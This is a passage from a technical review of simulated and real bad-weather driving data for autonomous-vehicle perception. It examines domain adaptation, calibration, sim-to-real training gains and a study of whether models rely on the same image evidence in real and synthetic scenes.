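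Cloud alone could explain the detector's whole loss in rain. SHIFT's rainy scenes are always cloudy, and the detector scored 41.3 in rain and 41.1 under an overcast sky. Segmentation scores fell by 4 points under an overcast sky and by 29 in rain, so cloud alone can't explain the segmentation loss in rain.

Part of the segmentation loss came from misclassified sky. In rain, the model labelled 25% of sky pixels as buildings, compared with 2% in fog. But if SHIFT's 23 classes count equally, even a 69-point fall in IoU for sky would lower the mIoU by only 3 points, so most of the loss must come from other classes.

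These losses also depend on how the model was trained. In a separate experiment with only 5,000 smaller training images, a segmentation network scored 69.1 on clear days and 8.9 at night. When the team also trained the network to outline individual objects, still using only clear-day images, its night score rose to 23.6 and its average over the six unfamiliar conditions rose from 24.9 to 45.1. The extra task may have taught the network to rely more on shapes, which change less than colours after dark.

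### Adapting through intermediate conditions

SHIFT's graded conditions allow a developer to carry out domain adaptation in steps, for example by adapting a model to light fog before heavy fog. Sun and colleagues compared this with adapting directly to the final condition, using segmentation as the task:

| Change | No adaptation | Direct adaptation | Adaptation in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
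| Clear to rain | 54.6 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Clear to fog | 62.4 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

The steps helped at night and in rain but made the model worse in fog. In all three cases, they changed the score in the same direction as direct adaptation did, but by about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. They seem to amplify the effect of the adaptation method, whether good or bad. This may be because the model learns from its own guesses about unlabelled images, so each step can pass its mistakes on to the next.

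The simulator supplied the labels in this experiment, but in practice developers use domain adaptation when they have no labels for the new condition. Without labelled foggy images to test on, they could easily miss that the model was getting worse.

### Adapting during the drive

In *test-time adaptation*, the model keeps adjusting itself while in use, on each new image as it arrives. Sun and colleagues tested a method called TENT, which tries to make the model more certain. For each pixel, the model gives every class a probability p, and the uncertainty is the entropy

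H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If the model gives a pixel a 60% probability of being road and a 40% probability of being pavement, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. After each frame, TENT slightly changes the layers that rescale signals inside the network to lower the entropy. This improves the model if its most probable label is usually right, but if it has labelled wet road as pavement, the update raises the probability of that wrong label.

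On drives from day to night, TENT did better than the other forms of adaptation when few sequences were available. With more sequences, adaptation in steps did best. But when the drive returned to daylight, the model's accuracy on clear daytime images did not return to its original level. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The model uses the same layers for day and night. TENT changes them to suit the current image, and its update does not reward the model for staying accurate on clear daytime images.

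The speed of the change matters too, because the model needed larger updates when conditions changed faster. On the short drives, the update size that gave the best results at night also caused the largest loss of performance by day. Sun and colleagues concluded that a model adapted in this way is not safe to use again in its original conditions.

A developer could keep a copy of the original model and return to it when the weather clears, but the system would have to recognise when that happens. *TTA-DAME* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a 2023 competition on SHIFT that takes a partly similar approach. The entry uses a network that identifies the current conditions and a specialised detector for drastic changes, especially from day to night.

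Newer methods forget less. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Adaptation*, leave the main network unchanged and adjust small modules added to it. They also keep the features of each detected object close to the average for its class in the original training data. They tested a detector on a series of SHIFT conditions that apparently ended with clear scenes, and then on SHIFT's gradual sequences. Some of the results, as mAP, were:

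| Method | Average, series of conditions | Clear scenes at the end | Average, gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.9 | 45.6 | 13.8 |
| DUA | 27.3 | 21.1 | 22.5 |
| Mean-Teacher | 37.1 | 41.6 | 18.4 |
| New method | 39.5 | 45.3 | 22.2 |

The new method gained 3.6 points on average and lost almost nothing on clear scenes. The paper describes it as the best on gradual changes, but with this network DUA scored slightly higher. DUA, which adjusts only the normalisation layers, lost more than half of its accuracy on clear scenes. A test on gradual changes alone would have missed that loss and made DUA look like the best choice.

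For segmentation, the gains on SHIFT's gradual sequences are smaller. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 2.1 points of mIoU on changes from day to night, 2.2 on changes to rain and 1.0 on changes to fog. In the same tests, TENT did slightly worse than the unadapted model at night and in fog, but had the highest mIoU of any method in rain. Fog is difficult outside SHIFT as well. *FogTTA* (2026) reports a gain of only 1.5 points of mAP from online adaptation on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs with artificial fog.

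A short test can also miss damage that builds up slowly. Lee and colleagues ran TENT ten times through a cycle of four artificial changes to Cityscapes photographs. On the images with altered brightness, it scored 70.1 in the first round, compared with 60.4 for the unadapted model. By the tenth round its score had fallen to 39.2. A car whose model adapted for months without a reset might have the same problem.

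### Whether the results hold on BDD100K

Sun and colleagues claim that conclusions drawn from SHIFT also hold for real driving data. To check this, they trained three detectors and three segmentation models on clear daytime images from SHIFT, and the same six designs on clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested each model on the other conditions in its own dataset. They report that the ranking of the methods and the pattern of decline were compatible between the two datasets.

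The results for one segmentation model, DRN-D, allow a closer comparison. The table also includes VIPER, a synthetic dataset recorded from a video game:

| Dataset | Clear day or daytime | Rain | Night | Loss in rain | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 47.9 | 37.6 | 20.6 | 22% | 57% |
| SHIFT | 83.6 | 54.6 | 42.8 | 35% | 49% |
| VIPER | 59.3 | 53.0 | 55.1 | 11% | 7% |

Performance falls more at night than in rain in both SHIFT and BDD100K, whereas VIPER reverses the order and makes both losses look fairly small. A developer who used SHIFT to decide which condition to work on first would correctly choose night. The sizes of the losses are less reliable, since the relative loss in rain is about 1.6 times as large in SHIFT as in BDD100K.

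Each model was trained and tested within one dataset, so the experiment compares two patterns of decline. These results do not show that SHIFT can predict how a particular model will perform on the road. To test that, researchers would have to measure the same model in simulated rain and then in real rain.

BDD100K is also an imperfect reference. The ACDC team found only 23 foggy images among the 10,000 with pixel labels, so any segmentation result for fog rests on very few examples. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across different conditions, points out that weather, lighting and type of road interact in BDD100K. This makes the dataset closer to real use, but a drop in performance on its rainy images may partly reflect where and when the rain fell.

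*RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHIFT covers only 12 of the 19 classes that researchers normally use to score Cityscapes, ACDC and BDD100K. It also criticises datasets made with CARLA for artificial-looking scenes that lack detail. The paper presents a rival dataset, and several of its authors work for the company whose simulator produced that dataset, but anyone can check the class count.

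SHIFT also tests training on a mix of simulated and real images. Adding 12,000 simulated frames from all conditions to BDD100K's clear daytime images raised a segmentation model's average mIoU in BDD100K's other conditions from 37.4 to 39.8. Its score on clear days rose by more, from 46.0 to 51.2, so the simulated frames seem to have improved the model generally rather than its robustness in particular. For detection, adding 5,000 simulated frames raised the average precision in other conditions from 26.5% to 27.4%, but adding 10,000 lowered it to 25.4%.

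### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A driving system that slows down when its perception model is unsure needs that model to be well *calibrated*, which means, for example, that it is right on about 80% of the pixels to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions × |accuracy − average confidence|).

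Suppose 60% of pixels have an average confidence of 90% but are right 80% of the time, and the other 40% have an average confidence of 60% and are right 55% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8%.

Sun and colleagues compared three ways of estimating confidence in segmentation. *Softmax* uses the class probabilities from a single run of one network. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the answers. An *ensemble* averages the answers of several separately trained networks. Again, the models had trained on clear daytime images. The table gives the ECE in per cent, so lower is better:

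| Condition | SHIFT, softmax | SHIFT, dropout | SHIFT, ensemble | BDD100K, softmax | BDD100K, dropout | BDD100K, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Partly cloudy | 32.6 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Overcast | 14.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Rain | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
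| Dawn or dusk | 43.7 | 27.2 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Night | 64.7 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| Average, unfamiliar conditions | 45.2 | 19.7 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

The researchers point out that, on average, the three methods rank in the same order in both datasets, with the ensemble first and softmax last. They take this as further evidence that findings from SHIFT transfer to the real world.

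The agreement is weak. In SHIFT, softmax is far behind the other two methods, but in BDD100K all three are less than one point apart. Three methods have six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The order in BDD100K also depends on the night images. Without them, the averages are 12.2 for softmax, 13.1 for the ensemble and 13.5 for dropout, which puts softmax first.

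Within individual conditions, the methods often rank differently in the two datasets. Softmax is the worst method in all seven conditions in SHIFT but the best in four of the seven in BDD100K. The difference is largest in rain, where its error is 64.3% in SHIFT and 7.7% in BDD100K. A developer choosing a method for rainy weather would reject softmax based on the SHIFT results but prefer it based on the BDD100K results.

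The calibration error of 64.3% is also surprising. An overconfident model can have an error that large only if at most 36% of its answers are right, which is hard to reconcile with DRN-D's score of 54.6 mIoU in rain. The calibration test may have used a weaker network, or the model may have been far too unsure of its correct answers.

The results do support a narrower conclusion, that confidence is much less reliable at night than on clear days for all three methods in both datasets. Sun and colleagues also say that calibration worsens as conditions move away from those in training. The SHIFT results fit that claim, but in BDD100K the ensemble was better calibrated in overcast weather, fog and rain than on the clear days it had trained on.

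*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) provides some later support for ensembles. It compared them with mixtures of experts, which combine several specialised networks, on corrupted images from the driving dataset A2D2. Ensembles often had the lower calibration error. Results on corrupted images are only indirect evidence about which method to trust in real rain.

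## Training on simulated bad weather and testing on real roads

A model trained and tested in a simulator can improve there without getting better on real roads. Researchers test whether simulated images help with real driving by training one model with them and another without, then comparing both on real photographs.

### Images from a video game

In 2016, commercial games had the most detailed simulated streets. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) used 25,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V. The researchers had no access to the game's code, so they recorded the data it sent to the graphics card. For every surface, this data included a shape, a surface pattern and a small program that computed its appearance. Pixels that share all three almost always show the same kind of object, so when an annotator labelled a patch of pavement, the software gave that label to every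 patch with the same combination in all the other images.

Labelling the whole set took 49 hours, or about seven seconds per image. Labelling one photograph took about 60 minutes for CamVid, a set of about 700 street photographs, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes.

A segmentation model trained on the game images and a third of CamVid's training photographs did better than one trained on all the CamVid photographs alone. Adding game images to the full CamVid and KITTI training sets also improved accuracy on each. These datasets were small, so extra examples could help the models a lot. The results provide little evidence about bad weather, because *IDDA* (Alberti, Tavera and colleagues, 2020) counts only one kind of weather in each dataset.

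### Why random textures can help

In *domain randomisation*, developers randomly vary the look of simulated scenes instead of trying to make them realistic. They vary it so widely that reality looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used this method to train a network to locate a small block on a table from a single camera image, so that a robot could pick it up.

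For each training image, the simulator gave the table, floor, robot and objects random plain colours, gradients or checkerboard patterns, so the images looked nothing like a real room. It also varied the lights and the camera's position, and added up to ten other objects.

If every simulated table were brown, the network might learn to find the block by its contrast with brown, then fail on a white table. When the colours are random, no colour cue works across the whole training set. Only the block's size and shape are reliable cues, and they are the same in reality. Randomisation therefore prevents confounding between an object and its usual surroundings.

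The network needed no real training images. The team tested the method on 480 real images of eight kinds of block. In many of these images, other objects stood near the block or partly hid it. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation.

A street is much harder to randomise than a table. The blocks had fixed shapes and lay at a known height, whereas pedestrians vary in both shape and position. A driving system also needs to recognise some colours, and randomising the colours of traffic lights would teach the model to ignore whether a light was red or green.

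### Simulated images alone and in a mixture

In *SELMA*, Testolina, Barbato and colleagues (2023) measured how well a model can perform when trained only on simulated street scenes. They modified CARLA to add night, two densities of fog, more traffic signs and hundreds of parked bicycles, and recorded 30,909 locations in 27 combinations of weather and time of day. The simulator generated new traffic each time, so the images of a location are not matched pairs.

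The team trained the segmentation model DeepLabv2 separately on four simulated datasets and tested it on Cityscapes. It scored 42.0 mIoU after training on SELMA, 40.4 on the Grand Theft Auto images, 28.6 on SYNTHIA and 22.0 on IDDA, compared with 67.4 after training on Cityscapes itself. SYNTHIA and IDDA share only 16 classes with Cityscapes, so their scores may not be fully comparable. Still, the model scored lowest with IDDA, which has over a million images, 40 times as many as the Grand Theft Auto dataset. This suggests that the number of images matters less than what they show.

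Testolina and colleagues also mixed the two sources, drawing each training image from SELMA or Cityscapes with a fixed probability:

| Simulated share of training images | Score on Cityscapes (mIoU) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4 |
| 5% | 68.4 |
| 50% | 61.8 |
| 100% | 42.0 |

The score for the 50% mix is calculated from a difference that the paper reports. A small share of simulated images raised the score slightly, but an equal mix lowered it by 5.6 points. The simulated images may not have been harmful in themselves, because a larger simulated share also meant that the model saw real images less often. Adding simulated images without cutting back on real ones might avoid the loss.

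The one-point gain at 5% may also have little to do with simulation. Mixing 10% of real images into SELMA's training data raised the score on SELMA by a similar amount, from 68.9 to 69.7. A little unfamiliar data may keep a model from relying too much on the details of its main dataset.

Rough labels helped much more. When Testolina and colleagues mixed SELMA with roughly labeled Cityscapes photographs, the score was 59.5, 17.5 points higher than with SELMA alone. According to Alberti and colleagues, rough labels take about 7 minutes per image instead of 90.

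### Adding weather to real photographs

Developers can keep a real photograph and simulate only the weather. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) started with 1,820 fair-weather daytime photographs from BDD100K. A separate model estimated the distance to every pixel. The team's software used these distances to make fog thicker further away and to place reflections on wet roads. The team applied seven effects at five strengths, producing 35 versions of each photograph. Because most effects neither move nor hide objects, the original labels still apply.

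The team took a segmentation model already trained on BDD100K and continued training it on each of the 35 versions separately. They tested the results on ACDC's real rain images, where the original model scored 50.7 mIoU:

| Effect added to the training photographs | Lowest score in real rain | Highest score in real rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| Wet street and lens droplets | 50.7 | 51.6 |
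| Shadow and sun glare | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| Overcast sky | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| Puddles | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| Dense fog | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Several rain effects combined | 48.4 | 50.8 |

The best version improved the score by 1.4 points, a relative gain of 2.8% according to the paper. Eleven of the 35 versions made the model worse. The most elaborate rain harmed the model most, and at full strength it no longer looked much like rain. The team's weather classifier labelled 798 of 800 full-strength images as fog and none as rain.

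Even the best reported gain is probably overstated. The researchers saved the model at 30 points during training and reported the version that did best on the same rain images they used for the final score. They also did not continue training on the unaltered photographs for comparison. Training with sun glare improved the score in rain about as much as training with wet streets did, so part of the gain may have come from extra training or from varied images in general.

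Assion and colleagues suggest choosing training images by their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a standard network extracts from them. Versions closer to real rain tended to give better scores, and the correlation between FID and score was −0.77. The five versions furthest from real rain had the five lowest scores, so the measure could help developers reject unsuitable images. It was less useful for finding the best ones, since the closest version, which had the strongest puddles, scored only 50.8.

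### The Bosch pipeline

Three researchers at Bosch, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, combined a simulator with the alteration of real photographs. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* describes a pipeline that turns labelled clear-weather photographs into labelled bad-weather ones:

1. CARLA simulates a drive in clear weather and records the position of every road user. It then replays the drive in fog, rain and darkness, which produces matched images of the same scene.
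2. A diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing random noise, receives the simulator's label for every pixel and a short description of the weather. It draws a more realistic picture with the same layout. It can also draw snow, which CARLA lacks.
3. The software blends this picture with the original CARLA image to limit invented or distorted objects.
4. A translation network called DAUNIT learns to turn clear images into bad-weather ones. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one part produces images while another tries to tell them from genuine examples.
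5. DAUNIT converts real clear photographs from ACDC into fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Objects stay where they were, so the photographs keep their labels.

Blending matters because a diffusion model may distort a cyclist or erase a distant car, leaving a label that no longer matches the picture. For each pixel, the software calculates

blended value = w × diffusion value + (1 − w) × CARLA value.

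The weight w is 0.9 for buildings and sky, where an invented detail does little harm, 0.3 for pedestrians and bicycles, and 0.1 for cars and traffic lights. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the diffusion image and 100 in the CARLA image, the blended value is 190 on a building and 110 on a car. The software also smooths the weights so that objects don't have visible edges around them.

The method needs almost no data from the target conditions. The researchers describe it as needing none, but they adjusted the colours of the blended images to match 20 real, unlabelled ACDC photographs for each kind of weather.

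### The gain on real images

The researchers tested their synthetic images by training the segmentation model REIN with and without them. REIN had already trained on Cityscapes and ACDC's clear images. The table shows its mIoU on real validation images after further training on different additions:

| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
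| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Simple image edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Final synthetic set | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The synthetic set produced a gain of 1.4 points overall and 2.7 points at night. The paper's abstract gives these as relative gains of 1.85% and 4.62%. Each result comes from ten training runs. The researchers call the gains significant at p < 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

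The largest gain, 3.1 points, came in clear weather. The score on all bad-weather images together rose only from 75.1 to 75.5, and it did not rise in fog. When SHIFT's creators added its simulated frames to BDD100K, results also improved more on clear days than in other conditions. In both experiments, the extra images seem to have made the model better in general without making it much more robust.

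Simple photo edits did about as well as the synthetic set in bad weather, with slightly higher scores in rain and at night and practically the same scores in fog and snow. To imitate night, for example, the researchers darkened a clear photograph, reduced its colour and shifted it away from blue. Such edits need no simulator and are quick enough to make during training.

The comparison is even less favourable to simulation than it looks, because the final synthetic set included these edited photographs. It also included CARLA images made more realistic by a diffusion model, and real photographs converted by a version of DAUNIT trained on plain CARLA images. Adding those two sources to the edited photographs improved the score only in clear weather. The final set included no images from the full five-step pipeline.

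### Which components mattered

The researchers chose the contents of the final set by training an object detector, EVA-02, on images from different versions of the pipeline. They measured its average precision on real ACDC images, where higher is better:

| Added to the clear images | Average precision, all conditions |
|---|---|
| CARLA images, used directly | 29.9 |
| CARLA images and diffusion images (ALDM) | 20.6 |
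| CARLA images and diffusion images (ControlNet) | 29.5 |
| Simple image edits | 32.5 |
| Photographs converted by DAUNIT, full pipeline with ALDM | 32.2 |
| Photographs converted by DAUNIT, without diffusion | 33.0 |
| Real bad-weather images | 36.4 |

ALDM and ControlNet are two diffusion models. According to the paper, using simulated images directly for training made the detector worse than training on the clear photographs alone, and ALDM's images made it much worse. Converting real photographs worked better, probably because the converted images kept the real cars, people and streets and changed only the conditions. The diffusion step did not help here either, since the best synthetic result came from the pipeline without it.

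*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* concludes that blending is essential, but its evidence is weak. The paper describes the images used to test diffusion without DAUNIT as unblended in the text but labels them as blended in the results table. It also doesn't compare the full pipeline with and without blending.

The original reason for using a simulator was to get matched scenes, but matching made no significant difference to detection. With one of the two kinds of discriminator tried in the GAN, average precision was 32.7 without matching and 32.6 with it. With the other kind, it was 31.8 without matching and 31.9 with it. Other choices had modest effects. For example, giving DAUNIT an estimate of the distance to each pixel raised average precision from 32.5 to 33.0.

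Replacing 10% of DAUNIT's simulated clear images with real ones also raised the detector's average precision from 32.7 to 33.0, but replacing 30% lowered it to 32.3. These differences are small, and the best ratio could easily differ for another dataset.

The images also did not always help with the weather they showed. Among detectors trained on one kind of synthetic weather, the one trained on night images scored highest in real fog, at 48.4, while the one trained on fog images scored 46.5. The pattern was similar with real images, where adding fog images gave a score of 44.6 in fog, compared with 51.4 for snow images and 51.1 for rain images. A developer whose detector does poorly in fog should therefore test several kinds of added data before settling on more fog images.

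### When to expect a gain

Simulated images are most likely to help when real labelled examples are scarce, as they were for CamVid. But in the Bosch study, REIN had no labelled bad-weather images to train on, and synthetic ones still helped little in rain, snow or fog. A strong model trained on many real photographs may already have learned most of what simulated images can add.

The simulator also has to reproduce whatever makes the condition difficult. At night, training on the synthetic set achieved 62% of the improvement gained by training on ACDC's real bad-weather images, compared with 16% in snow and 9% in rain. Darkness is fairly easy to imitate, as the success of simple edits shows. Snow covers kerbs and road markings, and neither an edit nor a translation network can reliably reproduce that without changing the scene. The low figure for rain shows that a rain setting in the simulator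 is not enough.

Training sets should still include some real data. DeepLabv2 lost 25 points on Cityscapes when SELMA replaced all the real training images, but gained a point when SELMA supplied only 5%. Too much simulated data can also reverse a gain. In SHIFT's detection tests, this happened when 10,000 simulated frames were added to BDD100K instead of 5,000. Developers can find a suitable amount by testing several ratios on real validation images from the conditions they care about.

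A fair trial also includes simple image edits, which take almost no effort and provided nearly all of the bad-weather gain in the Bosch study. Real images are more effective but take much longer to prepare. At ACDC's average of 3.3 hours per image, labelling its 1,600 bad-weather training images would take about 5,300 hours. Those images improved REIN's overall score by 3.2 points, more than twice as much as the synthetic set did. A developer who can't label that many could start with fewer, since even 100 labelled ACDC images helped DeepLabv2 more than domain adaptation did.

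## Checking simulated tests against real ones

When developers use a simulator for testing instead of training, it can give them false confidence, by passing a system that would fail in reality, or a false alarm, by failing one that would pass. To measure how often each error occurs, a tester needs results from the same situations in both worlds. Suppose that a car goes through 1,000 tests in a simulator and then through the same 1,000 on a track (the numbers are invented):

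| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 30 | 20 |
| Passes in the simulator | 10 | 940 |

The simulated and real results agree in 970 cases, or 97%. But a simulator that passed the car every time would agree in 96%, so high agreement is weak evidence that a simulator detects failures. This one missed 10 of the 40 real failures, and 20 of the 50 failures it reported were false alarms.

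Track time is expensive, so a developer may decide to repeat only the simulated failures. In this example, that would expose all 20 false alarms but none of the 10 missed failures. To find those, the developer would also have to repeat some of the simulated passes. A random sample of 100 of the 950 passes would still have about a one-in-three chance of including no missed failures.

### A virtual copy of KITTI

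Repeating whole drives is hard, so many researchers start by comparing single images. Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic dataset from 2020, recreates some of KITTI's recordings of German streets. Its virtual camera follows the real camera's path frame by frame, so each photograph has a matching rendered image. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) matched 2,126 such pairs from five sequences.

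SHIFT's comparison with BDD100K had no such pairs, so it could only compare patterns of decline. With matched pairs, a tester can compare simulation and reality at four levels:

- *Appearance:* do the two images look alike?
- *Output:* does the model give the same answer for both?
- *Evidence:* does the model rely on the same parts of the scene?
- *Verdict:* does the whole driving system pass or fail the same tests?

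3DB checked renderings against photographs by comparing model outputs. Matching outputs can be misleading. A steering model might choose the same angle for both images because it follows the lane markings in the photograph and an odd pattern in the sky in the rendering. The outputs could then stop matching when the simulated sky changes.

KITTI's fair weather also means that the pairs can't be used to check simulated bad weather. A developer can render a KITTI street in fog, but the dataset has no foggy photograph of that street to compare with the result.

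### Finding the evidence a model relies on

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a longer study by much of the same team, concentrates on the third level. It examines three models without changing their parameters. One predicts a steering angle. The other two are parts of YOLOP, a network for driving scenes. One marks the drivable area and the other marks lane lines.

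To find out which parts of an image matter to a model, the team's software looks for the smallest change to the image that shifts the model's output by a set amount:

1. It reduces the output to one number, s. This is the steering value, or the average probability that a pixel belongs to the drivable area or to a lane line.
2. It sets a target 0.1 away from that number.
3. It adjusts the pixels in small steps to reduce the total

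   (s − target)² + w × average pixel change + 0.001 × roughness.

The first term pushes the output towards the target, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages speckled images. The weight w rises halfway through, so the search first prioritises reaching the target and then doing so with less change. After 60 or 80 steps, the method takes the versions that moved the output at least 80% of the way to the target and picks the one that changed the image least. It then records how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels, to produce a map with high values where the image had to change.

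The software makes one map for the real image and one for the synthetic image. It averages each map over a 16-by-16 grid, then calculates the mean squared difference between the two grids. Safaei and colleagues call this distance *decisive-feature fidelity*, although a lower value means a closer match.

On a grid of four cells, for example, if the real image has values of 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0, and the synthetic image has 0.01, 0.04, 0 and 0, the distance between them is (0.03² + 0.03²)/4 = 0.00045. The total change is the same in both images, but most of it is in the first cell of the real image and the second cell of the synthetic one.

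The search may miss the true smallest change, but it is fairly repeatable. When the team restarted it five times from slightly different points on six frames, the maps for each model had average rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.93.

### Ten image generators

The synthetic images in this study came from ten diffusion models. Each one took Virtual KITTI 2's labels for a scene and generated a new image with the same layout. The team trained the baseline model only to reproduce Virtual KITTI 2's images. They trained three others to preserve the driving models' outputs as well, three to preserve the maps, and three to preserve the kinds of object the driving models relied on.

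Each generator drew 96 scenes. The table shows four of the generators, with results for the model that marks the drivable area:

| Generator | Similarity to Virtual KITTI 2 picture | Output agreement with real photograph | Map distance from real photograph (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| Trained to preserve steering outputs | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| Trained to preserve steering maps | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
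| Trained to preserve object types, drivable area | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.43 |

Similarity here is a standard measure of image structure that gives identical images a score of 1. Output agreement is the IoU between the drivable areas the model marks in the real and synthetic images.

All three generators aimed at the steering model produced badly distorted pictures, and the team treats them as failures. Yet the one trained to preserve steering maps had the highest output agreement of all ten generators on the drivable area, so a tester who compared only those outputs would have ranked a failed generator first.

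### How little the outputs revealed

If agreement in the outputs meant that a model was using the same evidence, then higher agreement should go with a smaller map distance, and the correlation between them should be strongly negative. Safaei and colleagues found these rank correlations:

| Model | 96 main scenes | 95% interval | 60 scenes from other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
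| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

None of the correlations is strong, and the one for steering has the wrong sign. Leaving out the three broken generators did not strengthen the link. On the 60 extra scenes, which the generators had not seen in training, all three correlations were close to zero. Appearance was no better a guide for steering or lane lines on these scenes, but for the drivable area it had a correlation of −0.41 with map distance, so more similar pictures tended to preserve the evidence for that model.

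The team also looked for comparisons that ranked well on appearance and output but badly on evidence, and found 426 among 2,880, or 14.8%. If the rankings had been unrelated, the expected share would have been 13.5%. Ranking well on appearance and output therefore did not make a mismatch in evidence less likely. The cut-offs were relative to this set of images, so 14.8% is not an estimate of how common such mismatches are elsewhere.

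Noise in the map distance could also explain the weak correlations, since a noisy measurement correlates weakly with almost anything. The team recalculated the distance with a second method, based on how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel. The two versions had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. For the steering and lane-line models, the choice of method largely determines which images seem to preserve the evidence. The drivable-area result is the most trustworthy of the three, and it still shows only a weak correlation.

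Outputs for the real and simulated images also agreed poorly. On scales that run up to 1, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. One of the paper's examples of high apparent fidelity is a lane-line case that scored 0.20, which is high for this set but still means that the model's outputs for the two images differed considerably. The study therefore provides less evidence about simulators that closely reproduce a model's real-image outputs, which are the ones developers would want to use.

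Another weakness of the appearance results is that they compare each generated picture with Virtual KITTI 2's rendering, while the outputs and maps are compared with those for the real photograph. This difference could explain part of the mismatch between levels.

### A fault planted on purpose

A weak correlation can't show whether the maps detect a real change in what a model uses. Safaei and colleagues tested this by building a model with a known fault. They added a small patch to the top left corner of the training images, with a brightness that encoded the correct steering angle. One copy of the steering model learned to steer by the patch and almost ignored the road. A second copy was trained on images in which the patch carried no useful information, so it had to use the road.

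On 60 new frames, the team set the patch to match the original model's prediction. Both copies then agreed equally well with the original model, scoring 0.66, so a test of outputs could not have told them apart, but comparing their maps could. The map from the copy that read the patch was 2.1 times as far from the original model's map as the map from the copy that used the road. It also put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would predict, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road.

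This is good evidence that the method can expose a model that is right for the wrong reason. It also shows how blurred the maps are. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, so 3.5 times the chance level is only about 17% of the map's total weight. The rest fell elsewhere, even though this copy barely responded to the road. In another check, the team replaced all of the steering model's learned parameters with random ones, and the new map still had a correlation of 0.56 with the old one. Some of what the maps show must therefore come from the image and not from what the model learned.

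The test has other limits. It compared different models on the same images, whereas checking a simulator means comparing one model on real and synthetic images. An earlier attempt to plant misleading cues in synthetic images produced no significant response, which the team attributes to its simplified method. The team also could not build a similar test for the two YOLOP models. The patch was in a part of the image where the road seldom appears, which probably made it easier to detect.

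### Which objects gained or lost weight

An engineer can learn from a map distance that something has changed, but not what to repair. Safaei and colleagues therefore used a segmentation model to label each cell of the grid as road, sky, pole and so on, and averaged the map within each class. Poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation carried less weight in the generated images than in the photographs, so an engineer might check how the generator draws objects beside the road.

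The list depends on the images and the model. When Safaei and colleagues compared KITTI directly with Virtual KITTI 2, they found that terrain's weight rose for the steering model and fell for the lane-line model. Results for small objects are also unreliable, because a traffic light or a pedestrian may fill only a few of the 256 cells. Rare classes like these are often the most important for safety.

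### Failing to improve the generators

If a map can show that a synthetic image changes the evidence, developers might use it to train a better generator. Nine of the ten generators were attempts either to use maps this way or to preserve the outputs. After correction for the number of comparisons, none significantly reduced the map distance or its object-level equivalent relative to the baseline.

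The largest improvement in map distance for any driving model was only 0.11 standard deviations. With 96 scenes, such figures were uncertain by up to 0.25 either way, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

The result conflicts with an earlier paper by members of the same team, who reported that such training helped. That work adjusted a few settings of a generator, while the new study retrained the generator's main control network and used different tests. Safaei and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two changes removed the benefit.

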